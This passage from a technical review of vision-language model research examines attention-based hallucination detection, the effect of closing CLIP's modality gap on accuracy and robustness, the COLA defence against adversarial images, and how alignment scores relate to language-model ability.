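Comparing the attention with the object's true location solves this problem, but the result depends on the layer. Shukla and Kira computed the IoU between attention maps and object boxes on 500 MSCOCO images. Early layers had low overlap and high entropy, middle layers had the highest overlap and the lowest entropy, and the overlap fell again in later layers. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) instead describes deep layers as the ones that focus on the relevant evidence, so no single layer seems to be right for every model and task. The result also depends on how many patches the researcher keeps. If they keep the top 58 and the object covers only four, the IoU cannot exceed 4/58, or about 0.07, however good the attention is. As with boxes,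 overlap is undefined when the object is absent, which is the case of interest in object hallucination.

There is good evidence that models need the image regions they attend to. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) masked the regions that its model attended to most, and accuracy on a visual search benchmark fell from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. Mann and colleagues masked the top 30% of attended patches and found smaller losses of 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. These results don't show whether attention can be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because a model may need to attend to an object to answer correctly and still attend to it when it answers incorrectly.

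### Do attention signals predict correct answers?

Most of the relevant studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the signal gives a randomly chosen hallucinated item a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. For example, if two invented objects score 0.9 and 0.4 for suspiciousness and three real ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the invented object has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

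Cao and colleagues give a counterexample to the popular explanation that models hallucinate because they attend too little to the image. When asked whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered yes, and attention mass was highest at the layer that produced the wrong answer. In a larger set of hallucinated answers, they checked which answer the model favoured at each layer. The layer with the most attention mass favoured the correct answer only 7.7% of the time, compared with 43% for the layer where attention varied least between neighbouring patches. High attention mass therefore does not prevent hallucination, though it may still be informative: the set contains only wrong answers, and most layers near the output would probably favour the answer that the model went on to give.

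Mann and colleagues' VLM Reliability Probe includes correct answers as well. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The pooled set has 3,090 items: 1,000 adversarial POPE questions, 90 open-ended questions, and 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations. The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the cluster count and −0.012 for spatial entropy. Both 95% confidence intervals lie within 0.05 of zero, so the null result is not due to a lack of data.

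A companion paper, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, compares these measures with other signals on POPE:

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial entropy and cluster count | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on internal vectors | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

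Measuring agreement takes ten runs, while the classifier needs only one. When all ten answers matched, the answer was correct 90.8% of the time. The classifier's scores deserve some caution, though. The paper gives the same three AUROCs, to three decimal places, for the 90 open-ended questions, which would be very unlikely by chance. In a separate comparison, a linear classifier on the last internal vector reached only 0.62. On two other question-answering benchmarks, the classifier beat the probability of the answer in only three of six cases.

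Attention predicted correctness somewhat better when Mann and colleagues trained a neural network on the full attention maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5. The network's AUROC was 0.725. The maps therefore contain some information about correctness that entropy and the cluster count discard.

In one failure case, PaliGemma answered "no" even though the dog's red collar was clearly visible. The model's attention formed a single tight focus, with an entropy of 0.321, among the lowest 15% in the dataset. Attention was concentrated on the relevant objects in 15% of the failures.

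Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, also found no useful signal in attention. A diffusion VLM starts with a fully masked response and fills in the words over many steps, in no fixed order. In one such model, LaViDa-LLaDA, they compared the attention of hallucinated and grounded words at three layers. The average attention per image patch was 0.0005 for both, or about 0.36 of the total over 718 patches, and the entropies were 4.41 and 4.40. They caution that averaging attention over the whole image may hide differences in particular regions. The step at which the model settled on a word was more informative. In two diffusion models, hallucinated objects came 22 to 26 steps later than real ones, out of 128, and this timing distinguished the two with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.67.

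Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, did find a difference. They had three VLMs describe 4,000 MSCOCO images, used GPT-4o to label each object mentioned as real or hallucinated, and computed two scores for each of these words at every layer.

The first is the Attention Dispersion Score. They keep the 10% of patches with the most attention, group adjacent ones, and drop small groups as likely sinks. If m is the attention on the remaining groups and Ĥ is the entropy of the attention on the background, scaled to run from 0 to 1, then

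ADS = (1 − m) × Ĥ

With m = 0.6 and Ĥ = 0.9, the score is 0.36. Lowering m to 0.1 with the same background raises the score to 0.81. Hallucinated words had higher scores, so their attention was more diffuse.

Cross-modal Grounding Consistency is the average cosine similarity between a word's internal vector and the 5% of image patches most similar to it. It measures representational alignment for one word and one image rather than for a whole collection. Hallucinated words had lower similarity, as expected if no part of the image matched them.

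A classifier trained on both scores reached an AUROC of 0.88 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.94 for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5. On POPE, its AUROC for LLaVA-1.5 was 0.75. SVAR, an older detector that sums attention over the whole image, scored between 0.68 and 0.87 on captions but only 0.37 on POPE.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, measure something closer to dependence. Their contrastive-decoding probe runs the model once normally and once with the image features set to zero, and compares the probabilities of each word:

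Δ = log P(word with image) − log P(word without image)

If "dog" has a probability of 0.6 with the image and 0.1 without it, Δ is log 6, or about 1.79. A value near zero suggests that the model predicted the word from the surrounding text.

In captions for 50 MSCOCO images, Δ identified hallucinated words with an AUROC of 0.588. Zhao and colleagues compare this favourably with the entropy of the model's predictions (0.380) and its confidence (0.401). But an AUROC below 0.5 means that a signal predicts hallucination in the opposite direction from the one assumed. If reversed, entropy would score 0.620 and confidence 0.599, both slightly better than Δ. On 100 images, the AUROC of Δ was 0.574. It fell to 0.464 when they averaged Δ over each caption, which reduces the effect of a single invented object in a long caption.

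Even if this signal is real, it would make a poor hallucination detector. Only about 1.2% of all words were hallucinations, compared with 1.6% of words in the lowest tenth by Δ. If a detector flagged every word in that tenth, about 98% of its flags would be false positives.

### Why the studies disagree

The choice of model cannot be the main reason, because studies of the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, found conflicting results. Mann and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.50 from the shape of its attention on POPE, and Nguyen and colleagues got 0.86 from the dispersion score alone on captions. The diffusion result may be different, since words in a diffusion model can also attend to later words, but it comes from only three layers of one model.

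Averaging over heads doesn't seem to be the main reason either. Nguyen and colleagues also average over them. When Mann and colleagues selected the heads with the largest effect on the output, attention features still explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness.

Training and the number of layers explain part of the gap. The 0.50 is for raw measures, while the 0.86 is for a classifier trained on labelled examples to weight every layer. When Nguyen and colleagues restricted the classifier to one band of layers, its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.72, close to the 0.725 that Mann and colleagues got from a network trained on full attention maps. That network had 18,432 inputs, so it may well have overfitted, and a few well-chosen features per layer might have done better.

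The AUROC also depends on which words are compared. Nguyen and colleagues compare hallucinated objects with real objects and leave out function words. Zhao and colleagues use 9,397 words from 100 captions. That is about 94 words per caption, roughly the full length of LLaVA-1.5's captions, so their comparison group must include words such as "the" and "of", which the model can predict without the image. These words have a low Δ without being hallucinations, which lowers the AUROC. A word's position has a similar effect. In LLaVA's captions, the average Δ fell from 0.39 in the first half to 0.07 in the second, so a correct word near the end can have as low a Δ as an invented one.

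Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, which adds another complication. Suppose a model's attention is always focused when the object is present and always diffuse when it is absent. If the model answers 50 questions of each kind and gets 10 of each wrong, its attention is focused for 40 of the 80 correct answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Attention then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for correctness, although it perfectly indicates whether the object is present. The AUROC is 1 if only the 50 answers that the object is present are counted, which are equivalent to mentioning the object in a caption, because attention is focused for all 40 correct answers and diffuse for all 10 hallucinated ones.

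The example is simpler than any real model, but it shows that the POPE and caption results may be compatible. Researchers could test this explanation by scoring LLaVA-1.5's attention on POPE separately for yes and no answers. If the explanation is right, diffuse attention should predict errors among the yes answers and correct answers among the no answers.

The type of error probably matters as well. If the model reports an absent object because it is common in that kind of scene, such as a vase in a living room, no region of the image corresponds to it, so diffuse attention is plausible. Other errors involve something that is in the image. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) used 50 matched pairs of questions about absent objects that resemble a visible one. When the question assumed that the absent object was present, the model's attention per answer token to the look-alike was 17.4% higher than in the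 matched case. *Contrast Where It Matters* likewise finds that a misleading region of the image can cause LLaVA-1.5 to hallucinate an answer to adversarial POPE questions. In either case, sharp attention would not be evidence that the answer is correct.

*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) also describes cases where attention is on the right region but the text gives the wrong attribute. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) examined 10,791 questions about attributes that the objects did not have and concluded that expectations from language do not drive this kind of hallucination, though they did predict errors about colour. In a counting example from Mann and colleagues, attention formed three separate clusters for three baseball players, but the model answered "four" with 92% confidence.

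Scattered attention can also be appropriate. Mann and colleagues found it in 22% of correct answers, often to questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day is rainy. An attention-based detector that works well for invented objects in captions may therefore help little with questions about colour, number or weather.

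## Proofs and tests of whether closing the modality gap improves robustness

Researchers can change the modality gap of a trained dual-encoder model without retraining it. They add one fixed vector to every caption embedding, or subtract it from every image embedding, then rerun the test. The weights, images and captions stay the same, so any change in the model's answers comes from the shift. This makes the gap easier to study by intervention than most other alignment scores.

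Liang and colleagues varied the size of CLIP's modality gap and found small gains in accuracy. A larger gap was best on three of their five datasets and a smaller gap on two. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 56.5% with a smaller gap, and on CIFAR-10 it rose from 90.1% to 90.8% with a larger one. They compared the original gap with the best one for each dataset, so some improvement was likely even if the gap has no systematic effect.

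These results measure accuracy, not robustness. A shift could leave every answer the same and still change how easily a perturbation would flip it.

### Why a gap can make labels fragile

*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, closing the gap does not change which caption is nearest to an image, and makes the nearest caption less likely to change when there is noise in the caption embeddings.

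Two captions and one image are enough to see why. Put the captions at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the image at (0.2, h). The horizontal direction carries the content, and h is the size of the gap. The squared distances from the image to the two captions are

(0.2 + 1)² + h² = 1.44 + h²

(0.2 − 1)² + h² = 0.64 + h²

They differ by 0.8 whatever h is, so the image gets the right-hand caption with a large gap or with none.

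If noise shifts the captions to (−1, d) and (1, −d), the difference between the squared distances becomes 0.8 − 4hd, and the label flips once d exceeds 0.2/h. The shift must therefore exceed 0.2 when the gap h is 1, and 1.0 when the gap is 0.2. The noise rotates the boundary between the two labels around the midpoint of the captions, so the boundary moves further at points farther from the midpoint.

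Random noise has the same effect. Suppose the right-hand caption moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each coordinate, and the left-hand caption moves by the opposite amount. The label then flips about 16% of the time when h is 1 and about 0.02% of the time when h is 0.2.

The general proofs depend on what Chowers and colleagues call the global orthogonality assumption. Under this assumption, the vector g between the mean of the captions and the mean of the images is at right angles to every direction in which captions differ from one another, and to every direction in which images do. In the example, g is vertical and the captions differ only horizontally.

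Take an image y and two captions x<sub>i</sub> and x<sub>j</sub>, and shift all captions by αg. Then

‖y − (x<sub>i</sub> + αg)‖² − ‖y − (x<sub>j</sub> + αg)‖² = ‖y − x<sub>i</sub>‖² − ‖y − x<sub>j</sub>‖² + 2α g·(x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>)

If g is orthogonal to the difference between the captions, the last term is zero. The nearest caption then stays the same for every image and every α, so accuracy cannot change.

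For robustness, put the origin at the midpoint of the two captions and let w = x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>, where x<sub>1</sub> is the nearer one. If η is the noise in that difference, the label survives as long as

w·y + η·y > 0

Closing the gap does not change w·y, but it brings the image closer to the captions, which reduces ‖y‖². The variance of the noise term η·y is proportional to ‖y‖², so the noise is less likely to outweigh w·y.

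This argument requires noise that has a mean of zero, is equally strong in all directions, and is uncorrelated across them. Chowers and colleagues extend it to noise with a non-zero mean, if the image is far enough from the boundary. For correlated noise, they show only that moving in some directions increases robustness, and moving in those directions need not close the gap.

The formula for shifted captions holds for any image embedding y, including that of a blurred or deliberately altered photograph. The proofs therefore also imply that an exactly orthogonal shift cannot change the label the model gives such a photograph, as long as the captions are intact. The shift can improve robustness only to disturbances of the embeddings that the model chooses among, which in image classification are the captions.

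### Tests with noise, quantisation and new answers

In real models, Chowers and colleagues found that the gap is nearly orthogonal to the differences between embeddings, but not exactly. Before shifting anything, they therefore remove the part of the gap that lies in the text subspace, meaning the directions in which the captions vary. If the columns of V are the principal components of the caption embeddings, the shift they use is

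g′ = g − VV<sup>T</sup>g

How much of the gap this leaves depends on the number of captions, since n captions can vary in at most n − 1 dimensions. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so its captions vary in at most nine of CLIP ViT-B/32's 512 dimensions. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so its captions can vary in all 512. If they do, g′ is zero and the method does nothing.

Chowers and colleagues acknowledge that g′ can be much shorter than g, and propose an approximate version that ignores directions in which the captions vary little. On ImageNet and MSCOCO, this version lowered accuracy by less than 1% and raised robustness by up to about 10%. For SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, the loss in recall@1 on MSCOCO was also negligible compared with the gain in robustness.

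They tested several pretrained models with Gaussian noise, averaging over 100 samples, on two tasks. In zero-shot classification, the model picks the class whose caption is closest to the image. In A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, they joined each possible answer to the question and the model picked the text closest to the image. In every model and task, robustness rose as they closed the gap and fell as they widened it, while accuracy stayed the same. Other kinds of uncorrelated noise gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

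The noise in the CIFAR-10 comparison had a standard deviation of 0.025 per coordinate. Over 512 coordinates, this gives the noise a typical length of 0.57, more than half the length of the embedding. The test is a good check of the geometry, but few deployed systems would add noise like this to their caption embeddings.

Quantisation is a more practical case: to save memory, a search system may round each coordinate of a stored embedding to one of a limited number of values. Chowers and colleagues divided the range from −3 to 3 into equal intervals and rounded both caption and image embeddings. Closing the gap before rounding made several CLIP variants considerably more robust. The best shift minimised the gap that remained after rounding, because rounding errors do not always average to zero.

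That range makes the test rather harsh. A typical coordinate of a 512-dimensional unit vector is about 0.04 in size. With 256 intervals, each would be 0.023 wide, so most coordinates would land within a few steps of zero. A system that fitted the range to its data would lose less to rounding and would probably gain less from closing the gap.

The assumptions fail for rewording, the disturbance that users are most likely to cause. Chowers and colleagues show a photograph that CLIP classifies correctly as a dog with one caption template and wrongly as a frog with another. Changing the template can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6%. When they compared over 400 templates on ImageNet, the noise from rewording was strongly correlated across coordinates. They also found that this noise has a non-zero mean and lies almost entirely within the text subspace.

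Closing the gap should not improve robustness to rewording. If the reworded captions stay in the text subspace, g′ is also orthogonal to the differences between them, so shifting them to close the gap changes no label. Yet Chowers and colleagues report that accuracy under rewording on A-OKVQA rose greatly as the gap closed.

The design of the test may explain this. Chowers and colleagues replaced the correct answer with another answer annotators had given to the same question, and the three wrong answers with random ones from the whole dataset. The new texts presumably differ from the originals in directions outside the subspace. But three new wrong answers change the content of the question as well as its wording, so the result is only weak evidence of robustness to rewording. They describe their experiments as a hint of the method's potential.

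### Why accuracy can fall as the gap closes

Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, tested the simpler correction that Liang and colleagues had used, which leaves out the projection. With x<sub>i</sub> for an image, t<sub>c</sub> for the caption of class c, and g for the mean image minus the mean caption, it is

x<sub>i</sub> → x<sub>i</sub> − αg and t<sub>c</sub> → t<sub>c</sub> + αg

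followed by rescaling every vector to length 1. Before the rescaling, the distance between the means falls to (1 − 2α) times its original size, so a strength of α = 0.5 closes the gap completely.

They applied 21 strengths, from −0.5 to 0.5, to CLIP ViT-B/32 on ten classification datasets. The gap shrank steadily as the strength increased. Average accuracy rose a little to a peak at a strength of about 0.1 or slightly less, where about four-fifths of the gap remained. It then fell, and at 0.5 it was 15.1 percentage points below the original model's.

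The reason is visible in the score that a class receives before rescaling:

⟨x<sub>i</sub> − αg, t<sub>c</sub> + αg⟩ = ⟨x<sub>i</sub>, t<sub>c</sub>⟩ + α⟨x<sub>i</sub>, g⟩ − α⟨g, t<sub>c</sub>⟩ − α²‖g‖²

For a given image, the second and fourth terms are the same for all classes, but the third varies by class. Sato and colleagues call b<sub>c</sub> = −⟨g, t<sub>c</sub>⟩ the class bias. It does not depend on the image, so the correction adds the same amount, αb<sub>c</sub>, to the score for class c on every image.

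The photograph of the car park has a similarity of 0.27 to the SUV caption and 0.25 to the bus caption, a margin of 0.02. If the bus caption's class bias is 0.06 higher, then at a strength of 0.5 its score gains 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03 on the SUV caption's score and exceeds it by 0.01. The label flips once the strength exceeds 0.02/0.06, or about 0.33. At a strength of 0.5, every other photograph in which the SUV caption leads the bus caption by less than 0.03 flips too.

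If a few classes have a high bias, the model assigns images of all kinds to them. Sato and colleagues call this prediction-level hubness and measure it with the Gini coefficient of the number of images assigned to each class. The coefficient is 0 when every class gets the same number of images, and 0.45 when 100 images are split among four classes as 10, 10, 10 and 70.

At a strength of 0.5, they ranked the classes in each dataset by their bias and compared this with three other rankings:

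| Ranking of classes by | Mean rank correlation with class bias | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images assigned to the class | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Increase since before the correction | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Images moved there from the correct class | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

The correlations are positive on all ten datasets, and the lowest in each row comes from a dataset of aircraft types. Across strengths, accuracy also fell as predictions became more concentrated, with an average within-dataset rank correlation of −0.92.

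As a further test, Sato and colleagues subtracted αb<sub>c</sub> from each class's score at full correction. Predictions became less concentrated on every dataset, and accuracy partly recovered in most cases. This evidence is less independent than it may seem, because the subtraction removes the only term by which the correction treats classes differently. Without the rescaling, it would restore the original ranking exactly, so the rescaling must have caused the loss of accuracy that remained.

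Class bias may also explain an odd result from Liang and colleagues. They had CLIP label photographs of faces from a list that included "thief" and several animals. When they widened the gap from 0.82 to 0.97, the share of faces given an offensive label fell in all seven ethnic groups, including from 15.7% to 13.7% in the group with the highest rate. CLIP chose more crime-related labels when the gap was too small and more animal labels when it was too large. We would expect this pattern if the shift adds a fixed amount to each label's score. The improvement would then depend on the labels in the list and would not be a general benefit of a larger gap.

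Full correction still lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 and roughly doubled the Gini coefficient when Sato and colleagues had a language model write richer class descriptions. A larger model, CLIP ViT-L/14, also lost 10.5 points on average and 22.0 on ImageNet. Replacing cosine similarity with a score that penalises captions close to many images halved the smaller model's average loss, to 7.4 points.

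### Other ways of closing the gap

Centring subtracts the mean image embedding from every image embedding and the mean caption embedding from every caption embedding. This makes both means zero, which closes the gap apart from small effects of rescaling. When Sato and colleagues centred the original model's embeddings, the change in accuracy ranged from −4.2 points on a dataset of flowers to +4.1 points on EuroSAT. With a generic caption template, the gain on EuroSAT was 15.3 points. Full linear correction also removes the gap but lowers accuracy by 15.1 points on average, so the size of the remaining gap cannot determine accuracy.

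Centring has a clearer benefit in search. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) applies it to collections that contain both images and texts, and finds that it significantly improves retrieval. In these collections, the gap can place a text query closer to an irrelevant text than to a relevant photograph. A classifier that compares an image only with captions does not have this problem. Sato and colleagues limit their conclusions to classification and say that reducing the gap may well help retrieval.

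Developers can also reduce the gap by training. CLIPRefine trains CLIP further after its original training, while AlignCLIP includes mechanisms for alignment in the original training. Sato and colleagues found that both reduced the gap while accuracy stayed the same or improved. They also counted how many predictions changed over the ten datasets, in the most and least accurate settings of two methods:

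| Setting | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Average share of right-to-wrong changes in the five most common destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear correction, most accurate | 3,487 | 1,556 | 39% |
| Linear correction, least accurate | 5,238 | 33,804 | 67% |
| CLIPRefine, most accurate | 6,430 | 3,547 | 46% |
| CLIPRefine, least accurate | 1,294 | 1,630 | 39% |

The worst version of CLIPRefine did little harm, and its new errors were not concentrated in a few classes. But CLIPRefine changes the encoders, so its gains could come from the extra training rather than the smaller gap. The evidence on AlignCLIP is even weaker, because the one public version uses a different image encoder and Sato and colleagues had only 20 data points for it.

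For CLIPRefine, more concentrated predictions were associated with lower accuracy on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was Caltech101, where some classes have many more images than others, so even a perfect classifier would give concentrated predictions. After Sato and colleagues divided the number of predictions for each class by the true number of images in that class, the correlation between concentration and accuracy changed from 0.80 to −0.98. The Gini coefficient of the predictions is therefore informative only when compared with that of the correct labels.

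### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Chowers and colleagues report that accuracy holds steady as the gap closes, while Sato and colleagues report that it collapses. The results differ because, before shifting anything, Chowers and colleagues use a projection to remove the part of the gap that is not orthogonal to the differences between captions. Without that part, every class has the same bias and linear correction is harmless.

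In the earlier example, the captions are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and an image is at (0.2, 1). If the mean of all the images is (0.3, 1), the gap leans slightly to the right. Moving the captions by the whole gap puts them at (−0.7, 1) and (1.3, 1). Their squared distances from the image are then 0.81 and 1.21, so the label flips to the left-hand caption. The projection leaves out the horizontal part of this shift, so the captions move to (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The squared distances are then 1.44 and 0.64, and the label stays the same, but a gap of 0.3 remains between the means.

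A gap that looks almost orthogonal can still do this damage. Liang and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.51 between CLIP's text embeddings, which implies that a typical caption lies about 0.7 from the mean. If the gap is 0.82 and two captions' offsets from the mean have cosines of 0.05 and −0.05 with it, the captions' class biases differ by 2 × 0.05 × 0.82 × 0.7, or about 0.06, as much as in the SUV example. On a plot of cosines from −1 to 1, both captions would seem to satisfy the assumption.

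A high robustness score also does not show that a correction is safe, because the score does not measure whether predictions are correct. Hubs could raise the score if a few classes win by wide margins. Sato and colleagues did not add noise to their corrected embeddings, and some of the least accurate settings might look robust in such a test.

### Deliberately altered images

An orthogonal shift of the captions cannot protect against an altered image, but other forms of alignment might. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, start from the observation that adversarial changes push image embeddings away from the captions they should match. Their defence, COLA, tries to restore the match when the model classifies an image, without any training:

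1. Have a language model write descriptions of each class, and collect 50 texts per class.
2. Find the 256 main directions of the text embeddings, and drop the part of the image embedding that lies outside them.
3. Crop, flip or resize the image to get five views, including the original.
4. For each class, find the cheapest way to match the views with the descriptions, where the cost of a match is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Choose the class with the lowest total.

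The last step is optimal transport. Suppose there are two views and two descriptions, all with equal weight. The cost of matching view A is 0.70 with the first description and 0.80 with the second, and the cost of matching view B is 0.85 with the first and 0.75 with the second. Matching A with the first and B with the second gives an average cost of 0.725, and the reverse gives 0.825, so the class's cost is the lower average, 0.725.

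Zhu and colleagues tested COLA on 14 classification benchmarks, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range. On altered ImageNet images, accuracy was 1.1% for CLIP ViT-B/32, 40.0% for an earlier defence called TTC, and 50.0% for COLA. On unaltered images, it was 62.1% for CLIP, 51.7% for TTC, and 62.8% for COLA. On nine other datasets, COLA raised average accuracy on altered images from 2.4% to 46.2%.

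The abstract gives an average improvement of 6.7% on ImageNet and its variants under attack. That figure is the difference between COLA's and TTC's averages over altered and unaltered images combined. On altered images alone, the difference is 7.7 points.

Most of the gain comes from using several views and descriptions, not from better alignment. When Zhu and colleagues ran COLA without the projection in step 2, they found that the projection added at most just over three points. This fits the results for TTE, an older defence that combines predictions over transformed copies of an image without adjusting the alignment of images and text. On a dataset of pets, TTE alone raised accuracy on altered images from 1.0% to 50.3%, compared with 77.2% for COLA.

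The projection probably does so little because it mainly rescales each image's similarities to the texts. If the text embeddings lie in the subspace, removing the part of an image embedding outside it shortens the image vector but leaves its inner product with every text unchanged. All of that image's cosine similarities then grow by the same factor, so the most similar class stays the same. Zhu and colleagues prove that the projection widens the margin between the correct class and its closest rival, but with a single view this is only a change of scale, which cannot correct a wrong answer. The projection can affect the result when there are several views, because the factor differs between them, or when 256 directions do not capture the texts completely.

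The EuroSAT results also suggest that the tests do not measure the worst case. COLA's accuracy on altered images from that dataset was 19.2% when the permitted change was 1/255 and 23.3% when it was 4/255. An attacker allowed the larger change can always use the smaller one, so accuracy against the best possible attack cannot rise as the permitted change grows. Across all nine datasets, COLA's accuracy fell from 46.2% to 24.6%, compared with 16.7% for TTC.

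Zhu and colleagues note that earlier defences of this type often failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. They caution that stronger defences could provoke more such attacks, and call for more research on them. COLA still outperformed TTC under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, where a different version of CLIP scored 29.6% on ImageNet with COLA and 16.2% with TTC. But they report no attack designed against COLA itself, so their results do not show how well it would withstand an attacker who knows about it. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) finds that existing defences of this kind deteriorate sharply as attackers are allowed to make larger changes.

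### Kinds of robustness still untested

In the exactly orthogonal case, closing the gap cannot change the predicted labels, so no experiment is needed for blur, sensor noise or a shift to a new collection of images. It is still unknown whether centring, CLIPRefine or AlignCLIP helps under these conditions. Sato and colleagues measured only accuracy on standard test images. COLA's results on unaltered images from four ImageNet variants are relevant to dataset shift, and accuracy on those images changed by between −0.3 and +1.5 points.

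In a text search for a photograph, the model chooses among images rather than texts. Closing the gap could in principle protect such a search against damaged photographs. But the main proof assumes that noise is uncorrelated, and blur or compression probably moves many image embeddings in similar directions.

A proper test of rewording would change the template or use synonyms, keep the wrong options fixed, and count how many predicted labels change with and without the correction. None of these studies reports such a test. The proofs do not cover generative VLMs, which write their answers instead of choosing the nearest caption, so a smaller gap could affect them differently.

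## Comparisons across models: what alignment scores predict

Much of the evidence on alignment scores comes from comparing finished models, which usually differ in much more than their scores.

### Training data and CLIP's robustness

CLIP's robustness to dataset shift shows that such comparisons can mislead. ImageNetV2 is a newer test set, collected in the same way as ImageNet's original test images. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on it, while CLIP loses about 6. CLIP also learned from captions rather than class labels, so language seemed a natural explanation for the difference.

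Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested that explanation. Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on shifted images too, so they first fit a curve β that predicts a standard model's shifted accuracy from its ImageNet accuracy. Then

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

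If models with 75% on ImageNet usually get 63% on ImageNetV2, a model with 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They then trained a CLIP model on the images with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with their class labels. Both followed roughly the same curve, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the CLIP model from OpenAI's pretrained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

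Fang and colleagues also removed most of the language from a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs that produces robust CLIP models. They trained an image encoder without captions, then taught it to classify the 1.7 million photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted images. A CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its more diverse training images, and that language helps only by making such images easy to collect.

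These models are much less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP, so the result may not apply to it. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) accepts that controlling for the training dataset is essential but calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. Even so, a study comparing CLIP with ImageNet classifiers would find that image-text alignment correlates with robustness, whether or not alignment contributed to it. The same objection applies to any correlation across models with different training data, possibly including the one between MIR and unsafe answers.

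### Does alignment rise with language ability?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that the better a language model predicts text, the more its nearest neighbours for each item overlap with those of vision models. Alignment with the vision model DINOv2 also rose with scores on HellaSwag (a test of common sense) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). If the trend continued, better language models would improve image-text alignment without training on image-text pairs.

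*Back into Plato's Cave* checks this by fitting a line to the 19 original language models and using it to predict the alignment of 36 newer ones. The quality of the predictions is

R² = 1 − Σ(a<sub>i</sub> − â<sub>i</sub>)² / Σ(a<sub>i</sub> − ā)²

where a<sub>i</sub> is a model's alignment, â<sub>i</sub> is the prediction and ā is the average of the newer models. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and negative if the line does worse than guessing ā every time.

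| Measure of language ability | R², original models | R², newer models |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wikitext (text prediction) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

Newer models without instruction tuning also gave negative values, so the tuning does not explain the failure. R² was negative on all six tests when CKA was used instead of neighbour overlap.

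But a negative R² does not rule out a correlation. If three newer models have alignments of 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16, and the old line predicts 0.17, 0.18 and 0.19, the predicted ranking is perfect, but R² is −12.5 because every prediction is too high. Models that beat the strongest of the original 19 on the reasoning and knowledge tests did not have higher alignment, which is more direct evidence of a plateau.

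Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, instead computed correlations across 21 language models, measuring each model's alignment with the vision model DINOv3 on 1,024 image-caption pairs at a time. The correlation between MMLU accuracy and alignment was 0.26 on CC3M, which has short synthetic captions, 0.46 on WIT, the Wikipedia captions from the original study, and 0.66 on DOCCI, which has long captions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the DOCCI captions to about a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the higher correlation. On DOCCI, alignment also correlated with ARC accuracy (0.73) but not significantly with GSM8K accuracy. They conclude that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough.

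The difference between datasets is uncertain because, with 21 models, the usual 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, at about 0.32 to 0.85 for the DOCCI correlation and 0.04 to 0.74 for WIT. Noisy captions could well weaken a correlation, since language models differ in how sensitive they are to wording. But the 21 models also include older families such as BLOOMZ, so the trend could largely reflect the difference between weak and good models. There could still be a plateau among the best ones.

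A high score does not require an especially capable model, either. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), a text encoder with 109 million parameters scored 0.184 on alignment with vision, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is 660 times larger, scored 0.154.

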